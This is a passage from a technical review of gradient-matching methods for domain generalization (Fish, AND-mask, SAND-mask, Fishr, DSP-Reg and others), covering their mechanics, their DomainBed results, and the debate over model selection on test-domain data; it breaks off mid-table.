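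$$-\alpha(\bar g_1+\bar g_2)+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\big(H_2\bar g_1+H_1\bar g_2\big).$$

The first term is ordinary training. The last bracket is the gradient of $\bar g_1\cdot\bar g_2$, so the second term increases the inner product. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, this method was about ten times faster than optimizing the inner product directly.

Shi and colleagues tested Fish on a dataset of squares and ovals in which every training domain has its own colour for each shape. The test images have randomly assigned colours, so only shape predicts the label. With 10 training domains, Fish scored 100% and ERM 50%, which is chance. ERM needed about 40 domains to reach 95%. When they filled the batches with images from mixed domains, Fish also fell to 50%, so its success depended on comparing domains rather than just batches. The same control gave less clear results on photographs and drawings.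 On OfficeHome, Fish scored 68.6% with the real domains and 66.5% with mixed ones, but on PACS Fish only matched ERM, at 85.5%.

A model can reach high test accuracy and still use spurious features. In a linear problem with four inputs, matching gradients raised test accuracy from 57% to 93%. ERM gave a weight of 2.8 to the invariant input and 3.3 to each of two spurious ones. With gradient matching, the weights were 0.4 and 0.2, so the model relied less on each spurious input than on the invariant one but hadn't dropped either.

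### Masks on the updates

AND-mask, which Parascandolo and colleagues proposed along with their inconsistency score, leaves the loss alone and blocks individual updates. It multiplies the average gradient of weight $j$ by

$$m_j=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }\Big|\sum_e\operatorname{sign}(\bar g_{e,j})\Big|\ge\tau\,|\mathcal E|,\\[4pt]0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With the threshold $\tau$ at 1, a weight is updated only if its gradient has the same sign in every domain, so weight 1 receives its normal update and weight 2 receives none. The method grew out of the geometric mean of the domain gradients, which is small whenever one of them is small. Parascandolo and colleagues kept only the signs because optimizers such as Adam rescale each weight's step, which would cancel most of the difference in size.

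Their main test uses intertwined spirals that separate the two labels in every domain, plus shortcut inputs that separate the labels more simply but differently in each domain. AND-mask reached perfect test accuracy, while IRM and several standard forms of regularization failed. They also shuffled the shortcut inputs to obtain the gradient that the spirals alone would produce. In an untrained network, this gradient's correlation with the full average gradient was about 0.4. The correlation rose as they raised the agreement threshold $\tau$, and near $\tau=1$ most of the remaining entries carried signal from the spirals. When they kept the conflicting entries instead, the correlation fell. This is direct evidence that agreement can pick out invariant *updates*, though only at the start of training and in a dataset built so that the shortcuts conflict.

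In Colored MNIST, the gradients for the colour shortcut initially agree in sign across the training domains. For a head that receives shape and colour as separate features and starts with zero weights, the mean gradient for the colour weight is −0.40 in one domain and −0.30 in the other, and for the shape weight it is −0.25 in both. All the signs match, so the mask passes every update, and the colour weight grows faster than the shape weight. The colour weight stops growing only when increasing it no longer reduces the loss in the 80% domain. With small steps, the weights settle at about 1.3 for colour and 0.9 for shape, compared with 1.7 and 1.1 under ERM. Colour still outweighs shape, so accuracy in the test domain stays at 10%.

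A mask also cannot move a model away from an ERM solution it has already reached, because the gradient there is zero and stays zero when masked. It can only make training stop earlier or reach a different solution. IGA and Fish change the objective, so they can move a model away from an ERM solution.

Another weakness is that the gradients' signs depend on how the network encodes its features. Suppose two domains have gradients (0.3, 0.2) and (0.3, −0.2) for a pair of weights, so their signs conflict on the second weight. If the network instead stores the scaled sum and difference of the two features, the same gradients become (0.35, 0.07) and (0.07, 0.35). All the signs now agree and the mask has no effect, although the between-domain variance is the same in both encodings. Koyama and Yamaguchi observed this effect in the linear problems mentioned above. On one problem, AND-mask had zero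 error when the inputs kept the two kinds of feature separate, but its error rose to 0.46 when a matrix scrambled the inputs. IGA had zero error in both cases, while ERM's error rose from zero to 0.03.

Shahtalebi, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2021) describe further problems with AND-mask in *SAND-mask*. With three domains and $\tau=1$, six of the eight possible sign patterns block a weight's update, so training can get stuck where hardly any weights move. They found that AND-mask could not solve the spirals without momentum, which keeps a weight moving in the direction of earlier updates even when the mask blocks the current one. The results also varied with the random starting weights and got worse when they added noise to the inputs.

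Noise can also make a sign test accept the wrong updates. In the colour-only model, the two domains' mean gradients have opposite signs, but in batches of 32 images per domain the signs agree by chance about a third of the time. Most benchmarks have only two or three training domains, which makes chance agreement likely. If the signs were random, half of all updates would pass with two domains and a quarter with three.

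Shahtalebi and colleagues replaced the all-or-nothing rule with a factor between 0 and 1 that also compares the sizes of the gradients:

$$m_j=\max\!\left(0,\ \tanh\!\left[\frac{1}{\sigma_j^2}\Big(\Big|\frac{1}{|\mathcal E|}\sum_e\operatorname{sign}(\bar g_{e,j})\Big|-\tau\Big)\right]\right),\qquad \sigma_j^2=\frac{\text{variance of }\bar g_{e,j}\text{ over domains}}{(\text{mean of }\bar g_{e,j}\text{ over domains})^2}.$$

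Dividing by the squared mean makes the measure independent of a feature's scale. A third weight, with the same mean as the other two but most of its gradient from one domain, illustrates the difference:

| | Domain gradients | AND-mask update, $\tau=1$ | SAND-mask update, $\tau=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 1 | 0.40, 0.50, 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Weight 2 | 0.90, −0.20, 0.65 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight 3 | 0.05, 0.10, 1.20 | 0.45 | 0.03 |

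In this version the threshold must stay below 1, because at 1 the factor is zero for every weight. In the Colored MNIST head above, the colour gradients of −0.40 and −0.30 are similar enough in size that SAND-mask also passes the first colour updates almost unchanged. On the DomainBed benchmark, neither mask matched ERM's average accuracy.

Cheng and colleagues' 2026 IGA is also a mask, since it shrinks updates whose gradients vary strongly between the four subject versions of a problem. It uses the variance only to scale the current update, whereas the 2020 IGA differentiates the variance to change the whole model.

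The 2026 mask has a firmer basis than AND-mask because it compares matched versions of the same problem. In PACS, a sketch and a photograph differ in pose and content as well as style, so their gradients can conflict for many reasons. When two versions of a problem are faithful to each other, conflicts should come mostly from the subject matter. But the mask cannot detect a shortcut that survives the rewriting. If the solutions follow a fixed template in all four subjects, for example, the gradients for copying the template agree, and the mask passes them along with those for the reasoning. Accuracy on unfamiliar problems therefore supports the method as a whole, but does not show that all the updates it passes concern the logic.

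### Different routes to a minimum

Two methods from 2025 look for better weights while keeping ordinary training largely intact. Ballas and Diou (2025), in *Gradient-Guided Annealing for Domain Generalization*, start from the observation that ERM's loss surface has many minima, some of which may generalize better than others. They try to find a good starting point early in training, in four steps:

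1. Train normally for a few hundred steps or fewer, starting from a pretrained network.
2. On each new batch, add a small random number to every weight, 250 times in succession.
3. Keep a change if it raises the smallest cosine similarity between any two domain gradients and increases the loss by less than 0.1.
4. After 100 such batches, return to ordinary training.

The search works on the weights as a whole and doesn't select individual weights or features. It also takes a lot of computation. With 250 candidates for each of 100 batches, it evaluates the domain gradients 25,000 times, whereas training takes 5,000 steps on four of the five datasets.

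Average accuracy over five image datasets rose from 63.9% with ERM to 66.3% with the search. The largest gain was on TerraIncognita, a collection of wildlife photographs from four locations, where accuracy rose from 46.1% to 50.6%. Adding the search to other methods also usually helped, by an average of 1.0 percentage point for Fish and 0.3 for AND-mask, but it lowered IRM's accuracy by 2.1 points. The sensitivity tests vary the size and timing of the random changes but not the rule for keeping them, so they do not show how much of the gain comes from agreement and how much from random movement early in training.

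Ballas and Diou also tracked gradient similarity on VLCS, which combines four photograph collections. The similarity fell under ERM as the loss went down, and stayed high with their method. They interpret the fall as a sign of domain-specific, spurious correlations, but convergence alone would produce it. At an ERM solution the domain gradients sum to zero. Unless they are all zero, the gradients must point in opposite directions with two training domains, and with three, as in this experiment, at least one pair must be 120 degrees or more apart.

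They claim only that invariance requires equal gradients, not that equal gradients prove invariance. In the colour-and-shape head, for example, the two domain gradients have a cosine similarity of 0.99 at zero weights, although both favour colour over shape. Selecting for agreement early in training would change almost nothing in this case, and ordinary training would then lead to the usual solution.

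Pareto optimal gradient matching, the method of Do and colleagues, changes the direction of each update instead. It trains a separate copy of the model on each domain for one or more steps and records the direction $h_e$ in which each copy moves. It then adds to the average direction $\bar h$ an extra push that favours the domain with the least to gain:

$$h=\bar h+\kappa\,\frac{\lVert\bar h\rVert}{\lVert h_\pi\rVert}\,h_\pi .$$

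Here $h_\pi$ is a weighted average of the domain directions. The method chooses the weights that minimize $h_\pi\cdot\bar h+\sqrt\kappa\,\lVert\bar h\rVert\,\lVert h_\pi\rVert$, and $\kappa$ limits how far the update can differ from the average $\bar h$. The name refers to Pareto optimality, a state in which no domain can improve without another getting worse.

With $\kappa=0.5$, the rule applied to the two weights at the start of this section gives domain 2 all the weight in $h_\pi$. The update changes from (0.45, 0.45) to (0.75, 0.33), so weight 2 moves less than half as far as weight 1. The expected gain in domain 2 more than doubles. The signs need care in an implementation, because the published algorithm defines each $h_e$ as the change in the weights during training and then subtracts the result, which would increase the loss.

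Do and colleagues also measured gradients under earlier methods. On Colored MNIST and PACS, the angles between Fish's update and the individual domain gradients fluctuated strongly during training, and agreement was no better than under ERM. They attribute this to the way Fish trains on one domain after another. Shi and colleagues had found, however, that Fish increased the inner product on the squares and ovals, where the domains differ only in colour. The two results are compatible if Fish aligns gradients well only when the domains are similar.

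Do and colleagues report that Fishr's gradient angles on VLCS were unfavourable for much of training and later resembled those under ERM. They consider this a drawback that slows convergence. This is expected, though, because Fishr matches the variances of the gradients and its penalty does not align their directions. The measurement shows that a model can improve on ERM's accuracy without better-aligned gradients, which is a problem for the view that alignment is what matters.

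With hyperparameters chosen on data from the test domain, Pareto optimal gradient matching averaged 71.7% over seven datasets, compared with 70.8% for Fishr and 68.7% for ERM. On Colored MNIST, the only one of the seven with a known spurious feature, it scored 66.3% and Fishr 68.8%, averaged over the three domains, each held out in turn. When Do and colleagues chose hyperparameters on the training domains instead, every variant they tried scored between 50.4% and 51.7%, about the same as ERM.

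One reason may be that this method, too, can converge to ERM's solutions. If each copy takes a single step, the extra push shrinks to zero as the average gradient does. Both 2025 methods therefore reach the same solution as ERM in a model whose loss has only one minimum, such as a head trained on frozen features. They can learn different features from ERM only in networks with many minima, and gradient agreement during training doesn't guarantee that the final minimum is better.

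### Scores for individual weights

In *Preserving Domain Generalization in Fine-Tuning via Joint Parameter Selection*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025) choose which weights to train. They start from a vision transformer with 86 million weights, pretrained on image-caption pairs. The network already handles many visual styles, and they argue that retraining all of it can damage this ability. Before training, they compute each domain's gradient and apply two filters to certain layers. The first keeps a weight only if its gradient is among the largest in every domain. The second computes how much each remaining weight's gradient varies between domains and discards the weights with above-average variance. Training then uses the ordinary loss and changes only the classifier head and the weights that passed both filters.

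The method trained only about 1,500 weights on PACS, 4,700 on VLCS and 500 on OfficeHome, not counting the head. Average accuracy over five datasets was 76.4%, compared with 72.2% when the whole network was trained. This is the clearest case of selecting weights, but the evidence that the selected weights are invariant is weak. The first filter removed more than half of the candidates, and the second removed only about another 10%. On OfficeHome, accuracy was 84.5% with both filters and 78.5% with full training. Removing the variance filter lowered accuracy by only about 0.2 percentage points at the best setting. Most of the gain seems to come from leaving the pretrained network almost unchanged.

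The order of the filters can also matter. In the colour-and-shape head at zero weights, the colour gradients are larger in both domains but differ between them, while the shape gradients are equal. If the first filter keeps both weights, the second discards colour, as intended. If the first keeps only one, it keeps colour, and the second has nothing to compare it with. The theory behind the second filter also contains an error, because the published inequality selects weights whose domain gradients have a *below-average* inner product, the ones in conflict. The filter that Pan and colleagues use does the opposite.

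Han, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *DSP-Reg*, score every weight by its mean squared gradient, the uncentred variance $u_e$. Their score is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of $u_e$ over domains divided by its mean:

$$c_j=\frac{\text{standard deviation of }u_e(w_j)\text{ over domains}}{\text{mean of }u_e(w_j)\text{ over domains}},\qquad \text{penalty}=\lambda\sum_j c_j\,\bar g_j^{\,2}.$$

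Like SAND-mask's measure, $c_j$ doesn't change with the scale of a feature. A high value should indicate that a weight encodes something specific to a domain, and the penalty is meant to make the model depend less on such weights.

On Colored MNIST, the score, like the variance gap, detects a problem but doesn't identify which weight causes it. In the colour-only model, $c_j$ is 0.27 for the colour weight, the bias and the unused shape weight. In the shape-only model, it is zero for every weight.

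A more serious limitation is that DSP-Reg penalizes the squared *average* gradient, which is zero at any ERM solution whatever the scores are, whereas Fishr penalizes the difference between the domains' variances. The best ERM solution also has the lowest loss, so it minimizes DSP-Reg's combined objective even if it relies entirely on colour. Sampling noise keeps the measured penalty slightly above zero, but with 32 images per domain and the recommended $\lambda$ of 0.001, the colour-only model's penalty is about 0.000001, compared with a loss of 0.42.

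Han and colleagues nevertheless report an average accuracy of 66.7% over five datasets, compared with 63.3% for ERM. On PACS, the full method scored 87.5% and ERM 85.5%. Setting every $c_j$ to 1 reduced the method's accuracy to 85.8%, which suggests that the scores matter. However, this also changes the overall strength of the penalty, and they kept the other settings fixed, so the change in strength may explain some of the drop. Computing the scores only once, at the start, gave 85.7%.

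DSP-Reg reportedly ran only 3.4% slower than ERM. This is puzzling because training on the penalty requires the derivative of a gradient, which normally takes another pass through the network. Anyone reproducing the result should check that the penalty's gradient reaches the weights, since a program that treats $\bar g_j$ as a constant would compute the penalty without training on it.

Han and colleagues present a plot of the scores of 2,500 weights from one layer, before and after training, as evidence that the model had become more invariant. Most of the scores fell substantially. But the plot doesn't include a network trained with ERM, whose scores might also have fallen. A lower score also means only that the squared gradients have become more alike across the training domains.

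## Accuracy on unseen domains

Ramé and colleagues tested whether equal gradient variances lead to better predictions in a new domain, first on two artificial problems with a known invariant feature and then on seven image datasets. Fishr did very well on the artificial problems. On photographs and drawings, it beat ERM by less than one percentage point on average. On Colored MNIST, its success depended almost entirely on whether they tuned the hyperparameters on the domain that was meant to be unseen.

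### Two problems with a known answer

The first problem is the linear one on which Shi and colleagues tested Fish, with one invariant input and three spurious ones. Ramé and colleagues trained a logistic regression on it:

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Weight of the invariant input | Weight of each of two spurious inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97% | 57% | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Fish | 93% | 93% | 0.4 | 0.2 |
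| Fishr, centred variances | 93% | 93% | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Fishr, uncentred variances | 93% | 93% | 1.9 | 0.9 |

The third spurious input has a weight of zero in every model. Under Fishr, accuracy is the same in training and test, which suggests that the invariant input usually decides the prediction. But the model still uses the other two spurious inputs. In the centred version, their weights add up to 2.4, compared with 2.0 for the invariant input.

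For Colored MNIST, Ramé and colleagues reused the IRM settings, which came from a random search of 50 trials for IRM, so Fishr had no tuning of its own. Each batch held 25,000 images, half of the training data, which makes sampling noise negligible. Besides the test domain with reversed colours, they also tested the networks on grey digits. The accuracies are averages over ten runs:

| Method | Training | Reversed colours | Grey digits |
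|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 86.4% | 14.0% | 71.0% |
| IRM | 71.0% | 65.6% | 66.1% |
| V-REx | 71.7% | 67.2% | 68.6% |
| Fishr on the head | 71.0% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| Fishr on all weights | 69.6% | 71.2% | 70.2% |
| Fishr on the extractor only | 65.6% | 73.8% | 70.0% |

A classifier that uses only shape can reach at most 75% accuracy, so Fishr is close to the best possible result. On grey digits (last column), ERM scores 71.0%, slightly more than any version of Fishr. The ERM network had therefore learned to recognize shapes just as well, but it relied on colour whenever colour was available. Fishr's improvement of more than 55 points comes from suppressing colour, not from recognizing digits better.

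The highest test score is less impressive than it looks, because the network with the penalty on the extractor only seems to have learned a slight negative association between colour and label, which helps when the colours are reversed. Its accuracy rises from 65.6% where colour usually agrees with the label to 70.0% without colour and 73.8% where colour usually disagrees. A network that ignored colour would have about the same accuracy in all three columns, as the version with the penalty on all weights nearly does. The overcorrection disappeared when Ramé and colleagues matched uncentred variances instead, which gave accuracies of 71.5%, 70.0% and 69.1%.

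Without the random label flips, shape predicts the label perfectly, so there is much less room to improve on ERM. ERM scores 91.8% on reversed colours, IRM 82.2% and the versions of Fishr between 93.5% and 95.3%. V-REx and Fishr on the head both score 95.3% on reversed colours and 94.1% on grey digits. This fits the earlier finding that Fishr reacts to colour because it compares prediction errors, which V-REx does more directly.

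### The DomainBed protocol

DomainBed, the benchmark of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, was a response to a literature in which every paper used its own networks, datasets and tuning. It gives each method the same number of attempts. Two of its seven datasets are artificial: Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST, in which each domain shows digits turned by a different angle. The other five are VLCS, PACS, OfficeHome, TerraIncognita and DomainNet. For each dataset, the procedure is:

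1. Choose one domain as the unseen one, and split every domain into a part with 80% of the images and a part with 20%.
2. Draw 20 random combinations of hyperparameters, and train one network with each on the larger parts of the remaining domains.
3. Use the smaller parts to select one of the 20 networks.
4. Measure that network's accuracy on the larger part of the unseen domain.
5. Repeat the procedure with every other domain as the unseen one, and repeat the whole study three times with new random choices.

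The seven datasets have 31 domains in total, so evaluating one method takes at least 1,860 training runs. For the five datasets of photographs and drawings, training starts from a ResNet-50, a standard image network, already trained to classify ImageNet images. Random crops, flips and colour changes make the training images more varied.

The third step can follow different rules. Training-domain selection picks the network with the highest accuracy on the smaller parts of the training domains. Test-domain selection uses the smaller part of the unseen domain instead, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call it the oracle. To limit the use of the unseen domain, they test each of the 20 networks on it only once, at the end of training.

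Most of the published gains disappeared under this protocol. In the final version of their study, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared fourteen algorithms and found that none beat ERM by more than one percentage point on average. Their implementation of ERM also outperformed the previously published results. They attribute this to a larger network, more varied training images and careful tuning.

### Fishr's scores in 2022

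Ramé and colleagues ran Fishr through this protocol and took the scores of most other methods from the DomainBed paper. CORAL, which aligns features and ignores labels, was the strongest competitor on average:

| Dataset | ERM, test-domain selection | CORAL, test-domain selection | Fishr, test-domain selection | ERM, training-domain selection | CORAL, training-domain selection | Fishr, training-domain selection |
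|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 57.8 | 58.6 | 68.8 | 51.5 | 51.5 | 52.0 |
| Rotated MNIST | 97.8 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| VLCS | 77.6 | 77.7 | 78.2 | 77.5 | 78.8 | 77.8 |
| PACS | 86.7 | 87.1 | 86.9 | 85.5 | 86.2 | 85.5 |
| OfficeHome | 66.4 | 68.4 | 68.2 | 66.5 | 68.7 | 67.8 |
| TerraIncognita | 53.0 | 52.8 | 53.6 | 46.1 | 47.6 | 47.4 |
| DomainNet | 41.3 | 41.8 | 41.8 | 40.9 | 41.5 | 41.7 |
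| Average | 68.7 | 69.2 | 70.8 | 66.6 | 67.5 | 67.1 |
| Average without Colored MNIST | 70.5 | 71.0 | 71.1 | 69.1 | 70.1 | 69.7 |

With test-domain model selection, Fishr has the highest average accuracy of the 18 methods compared. About three quarters of its lead over ERM comes from Colored MNIST. Without that dataset, it leads CORAL by 0.1 points and ERM by 0.6. With training-domain model selection, CORAL is ahead of Fishr whether or not Colored MNIST is included.

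On the five real datasets, Fishr's average gain over ERM is 0.7 points under both selection rules. The gains on OfficeHome and DomainNet are the most reliable, because they exceed the standard errors in both cases. The domains in these two datasets differ mainly in how the images look. CORAL's success suggests that a method can do well on them without comparing prediction errors or even using labels.

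Ramé and colleagues stress that, with test-domain selection, Fishr was the only method to beat ERM on all five real datasets. This result depends on the range of penalty weights searched. When they raised the upper limit of $\lambda$ from 10,000 to 100,000, the average hardly changed, but the score on TerraIncognita fell from 53.6% to 52.2%, below ERM. The ERM baseline has also changed. In the first release of DomainBed, ERM averaged 67.0% with training-domain selection, only 0.1 points less than Fishr's later score.

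### The domain with reversed colours

Colored MNIST also contributes less to the comparison than a full dataset should, because only one of its three domains is a real test when unseen. Colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in the first domain, 80% in the second and 10% in the third, which is the real test. When the 90% domain is unseen, colour agrees with the label 45% of the time on average across the two training domains. When the 80% domain is unseen, the average is 50%. In both cases colour is nearly useless in training, so ERM learns shape by itself and almost every method scores between 70% and 75%.

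The remaining case is the usual one, with training on the 80% and 90% domains and a test on reversed colours:

| Method | Tuned on the reversed-colour domain | Tuned on the training domains |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 28.7% | 10.0% |
| IRM | 58.5% | 10.2% |
| V-REx | 55.2% | 10.2% |
| V-REx with Fishr's moving average | 59.9% | 9.8% |
| Fishr | 58.9% | 10.1% |
| Fishr with matching of mean gradients as well | 66.3% | 10.1% |

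When Ramé and colleagues tuned Fishr on the training domains, it was no more accurate than ERM, and both were about as accurate as a model that relies on colour. The same is true of all 17 methods with a published score for this domain, which range from 9.8% to 10.5%.

This failure comes from the selection step. A network that follows colour is right on about 85% of the held-out training images, while a network that uses only shape, the ideal solution, is right on at most 75%. If the 20 runs include one of each, training-domain selection will choose the one that follows colour. A Fishr search is likely to include such a run, because some of its hyperparameter combinations amount to almost pure ERM.

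The first column also needs caution, because tuning on the reversed colours nearly triples the accuracy of ERM, which has no penalty. Part of every score in that column therefore comes from choosing among 20 networks. V-REx also does as well as Fishr once it has a moving average, so there is no sign on this problem that gradient variances contain more information about colour than average losses do. Fishr does better than V-REx on other datasets, such as OfficeHome, where V-REx scores 65.7%, below ERM.

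### The dispute over hyperparameter selection

Ramé and colleagues presented the test-domain scores as their main result, put the training-domain scores in an appendix and defended the choice there. They argue that training-domain selection can make it useless to learn an invariant feature, because a model that relies on the spurious one is selected whenever that feature predicts better in training. Networks with equal accuracy on the training domains can also behave very differently in a new one, and selecting by that accuracy tends to result in a weak penalty. Selection on the test domain can instead adapt the penalty, since the best $\lambda$ will be small if the correlations that vary between domains still help in the new domain and large if they do harm. They also consider it unrealistic that anyone would install a model somewhere new without labelling a few examples to check that it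 works.

*Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) supports the first of these arguments. In its experiments, some networks had high accuracy on the held-out training data but poor accuracy in the test domain. The paper argues that the spurious correlation in the held-out data misled model selection, and suggests that many methods may have low DomainBed scores for this reason.

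Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not accept test-domain selection as a valid way to compare methods, because domain generalization allows the learner no data from the test domain. They include it only to show what a better selection rule might achieve. They regard a method without its own selection rule as incomplete, and they point out that anyone with labelled data from the new domain could train on it.

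Hemati and colleagues object that the oracle favours methods with more hyperparameters and training tricks, such as the warm-up and the moving average. Fishr has both, plus the penalty weight. Like every other method, it gets no more than 20 attempts, but its attempts produce a more varied set of networks to choose from. Ramé and colleagues count the ability to adapt $\lambda$ to the test domain in favour of the oracle, but this is the same advantage that Hemati and colleagues object to.

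*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) is about fair comparison, and it keeps to training-domain selection to prevent information from leaking from the test domain. It concedes that this may not be the best selection method, since accuracy on the training domains often doesn't match accuracy on the test domain.

The strength of the practical defence depends on how many labels the choice requires. For the reversed colours, 20 labelled images would be enough, since a network with 10% accuracy gets about two right and one with 59% gets about twelve. A hospital that checked a new system on 20 cases would notice a failure of this size. The benchmark provides far more labels for the real datasets. The smaller part of an average PACS domain contains about 500 labelled images, and that of a DomainNet domain contains nearly 20,000. Even with 500 images, an accuracy of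 87% has a standard error of 1.5 points, which is too large to identify settings that are better by half a point.

Using test-domain labels for tuning can improve accuracy more than adding the Fishr penalty. On TerraIncognita, tuning on the test domain instead of the training domains raises ERM's accuracy from 46.1% to 53.0%. Adding Fishr with the same tuning raises it by another 0.6 points.

With some settings, Fishr trains a network that mostly resists the reversed colours and reaches 58.9% accuracy. A developer who tunes for accuracy on the training domains will not find those settings and will get 10.1% instead. The lower figure is the relevant one for someone who has no labels from the new domain, which is the situation Fishr was designed for.

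Other selection rules could help in principle. DomainBed includes one that leaves out each training domain in turn, trains on the others and measures accuracy on the one left out. This helps little with the reversed colours. With two training domains, each run trains on a single domain, so there are no variances to match across domains and the Fishr penalty is always zero. Colour also predicts the label well in whichever domain is left out. Ramé and colleagues suggest selecting by calibration on the training domains, meaning how well a network's confidence matches its accuracy. This could work, because the colour-only model's confidence is wrong in both training domains and the shape-only model's is right in both. The rule would also have to require some accuracy, since a network that always answers 50% is perfectly calibrated here.

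### Fresh runs and copied scores

Papers on new methods often compare them with Fishr, but the Fishr scores they report aren't necessarily new measurements. Do and colleagues, for instance, list Fishr at 70.8% in their 2025 comparison. Their Fishr figures match those of 2022 on all seven datasets, including the standard errors, so they were almost certainly copied. Their table therefore provides evidence about their own method but doesn't replicate the Fishr results.

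Chen and colleagues did run Fishr again in 2025. They used the DomainBed software with a small vision transformer in place of the ResNet-50, and chose the hyperparameters on the test domain:

| Dataset | ERM | CORAL | Fishr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 54.5 | 55.7 | 62.0 |
| Rotated MNIST | 97.8 | 98.0 | 97.9 |
| VLCS | 76.9 | 75.9 | 77.5 |
| PACS | 80.2 | 80.2 | 81.5 |
| TerraIncognita | 36.5 | 33.6 | 37.3 |
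| Average | 69.2 | 68.7 | 71.2 |

The results are similar to those of 2022. Fishr leads ERM by 2.1 points on average, and nearly three quarters of the lead comes from Colored MNIST. On the three real datasets, it gains 0.9 points on average, but only the gain on PACS is clearly larger than the standard errors. CORAL, second in 2022, falls behind ERM. Fishr's small advantage on real images therefore also appears with a different research group and network, though again with help from test-domain labels.

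Fishr also increased training time and memory use more than Ramé and colleagues had found. On PACS, a training step took 0.68 seconds with Fishr and 0.36 with ERM, and Fishr needed about twice as much memory. In the original measurements, both increases were below 3%. Since both groups applied the penalty only to the head, the difference probably comes from the software or hardware.

*A Controlled Evaluation of Curvature-Inspired Scalar Feature Scaling for Domain Generalization* (Gupta and Sethi, October 2026) gives an idea of how careful such comparisons have to be. It tested HyperDG, which divides the features of each training domain by a learned number. The study doesn't include Fishr, and its "curvature" refers to the geometry of curved spaces, not the Hessian of the loss. But it has several controls that the Fishr evaluations lack. Gupta and Sethi ran ERM themselves, in the same software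 and with the same pretrained network, and used only the training domains to select a checkpoint. They completed 384 runs, covering six versions of training on four datasets, with four unseen domains and four random seeds each.

HyperDG scored below ERM on all four datasets, by 1.6 points on average. Gupta and Sethi do not claim a real difference, because their main statistical test treats each dataset as one observation. If there were no difference, one method would win on all four datasets in 2 out of 16 cases. This gives a p-value of 0.125 before correction for multiple tests, the lowest the test can give with four datasets. The same test would give a p-value of about 0.06 for Fishr's five wins on five real datasets in 2022.

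A control condition in the study used the HyperDG program with all the additional loss terms switched off and the scaling fixed. It also scored below ERM, by 1.7 points on average, so the deficit seems to come from incidental differences between the two programs and not from the learned scaling. For example, the HyperDG program passes images through the network six times per step where ERM does so once, which changes the averages that batch normalization collects. Incidental differences like this can change accuracy by more than twice Fishr's average gain on real images.

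Gupta and Sethi also found that one of the loss terms was exactly zero in every run because the program took the gradient with respect to the wrong copy of a variable. A method can evidently be run hundreds of times with one of its main components missing, as happened with the IGA code in DomainBed.

Their ERM results also show the danger of copying scores. ERM reached 70.2% on OfficeHome, compared with 66.5% in the 2022 table. The most likely reason is better pretrained weights for the same ResNet-50, although other training details also differed. The 3.7-point increase is almost three times what Fishr gained on OfficeHome with training-domain selection. A new method that used these weights but took its baselines from the old table would appear to be a major advance even if the method itself did not improve accuracy.

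### Large pretrained models

Better starting weights have changed the field more than any penalty. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, used large pretrained models as feature extractors for PACS, left their weights unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on the features. The training was ordinary ERM on three styles, with a test on the fourth:

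| Feature extractor | Small version | Large version |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| DINOv2 | 87.6% | 96.1% |
| DINOv3 | 91.7% | 95.4% |

On PACS, ERM and Fishr both score 85.5% with a ResNet-50 and training-domain selection. The large CLIP model misclassifies only 1.4% of the images, so no method could improve on it by more than 1.4 points, and PACS is hardly useful any more for telling good methods from bad ones. It is also doubtful that the held-out style is still unseen, since CLIP was trained on a huge number of captioned web images, which presumably included many paintings, cartoons and sketches.

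Zhu and colleagues say ERM does well on such datasets because a single classifier can be the best one in every domain. A drawing of a horse has the same label in any style, so information about the domain doesn't improve a sufficiently flexible model. They confirmed this by giving the classifier a short description of the style, which helped by up to 1.6 points with small extractors but didn't help with the large CLIP model.

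Methods that look for one rule for all domains, such as IRM and CORAL, can't help much, however, when the right answer depends on the domain. In a second experiment, each domain was a person who had rated the sentiment of sentences, and the raters often disagreed about the same sentence. ERM predicted 49.1% of the ratings correctly, IRM 48.1% and CORAL 48.4%. When Zhu and colleagues added the rater's age, region and similar details to the input, accuracy rose to 90.5%, a surprisingly large increase.

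Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had already asked in 2020 whether these were the right datasets. They noted that anyone who wanted to classify cartoons could easily collect labelled ones, and suggested medical images from different hospitals and self-driving cars in different cities as more realistic tests. PACS is saturated partly because it tests a change of style, which broad pretraining handles best.

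Pretraining offers less protection against a spurious correlation. A powerful extractor would supply both the colour and the shape of a digit, and a classifier trained on the two Colored MNIST domains would still rely on colour. Chen and colleagues tested Fishr on pretrained features in problems of this kind. They used a CLIP model for two image datasets, Waterbirds, where the background is misleading, and CelebA, which consists of photographs of celebrities. For MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, they used a language model. Before training the classifier, they transformed the features to remove spurious information. The usual measure here is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in whichever combination of label and spurious feature the model handles worst:

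| Dataset | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, Fishr | All images or texts, ERM | All images or texts, Fishr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 84.6% | 86.1% | 89.5% | 89.8% |
| CelebA | 72.2% | 69.6% | 78.8% | 74.0% |
| MultiNLI | 68.8% | 71.6% | 81.2% | 81.4% |

Fishr raised worst-group accuracy on two datasets and lowered it on the third, where it also reduced overall accuracy by almost five points. Because these groups also occur in the training data, the experiment tests resistance to a known spurious feature rather than prediction in a new domain. The feature extractor was also frozen, so Fishr could only reweight its features.

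## When matching gradients do not show invariance

The size of the gap between domains does not reliably show whether a model relies on invariant features, because the gap can be zero for a model that depends entirely on colour and large for one that uses only shape. The examples below use the same two-label head as before, in which the gradient of a weight is the prediction error multiplied by the feature.

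### Spurious features that leave no gap

In the colour-only model, the mean gradient of the colour weight is the model's confidence minus $q$, the fraction of a domain's images in which colour agrees with the label. The centred variance is $q(1-q)$ at any confidence. For two domains, the variance gap is therefore

$$\big|q_1(1-q_1)-q_2(1-q_2)\big|=|q_1-q_2|\cdot|1-q_1-q_2| .$$

The gap disappears if colour is equally reliable in both domains, and also if the two fractions add up to 1:

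| Colour agrees with the label | Centred variances | Variance gap | Difference in mean gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
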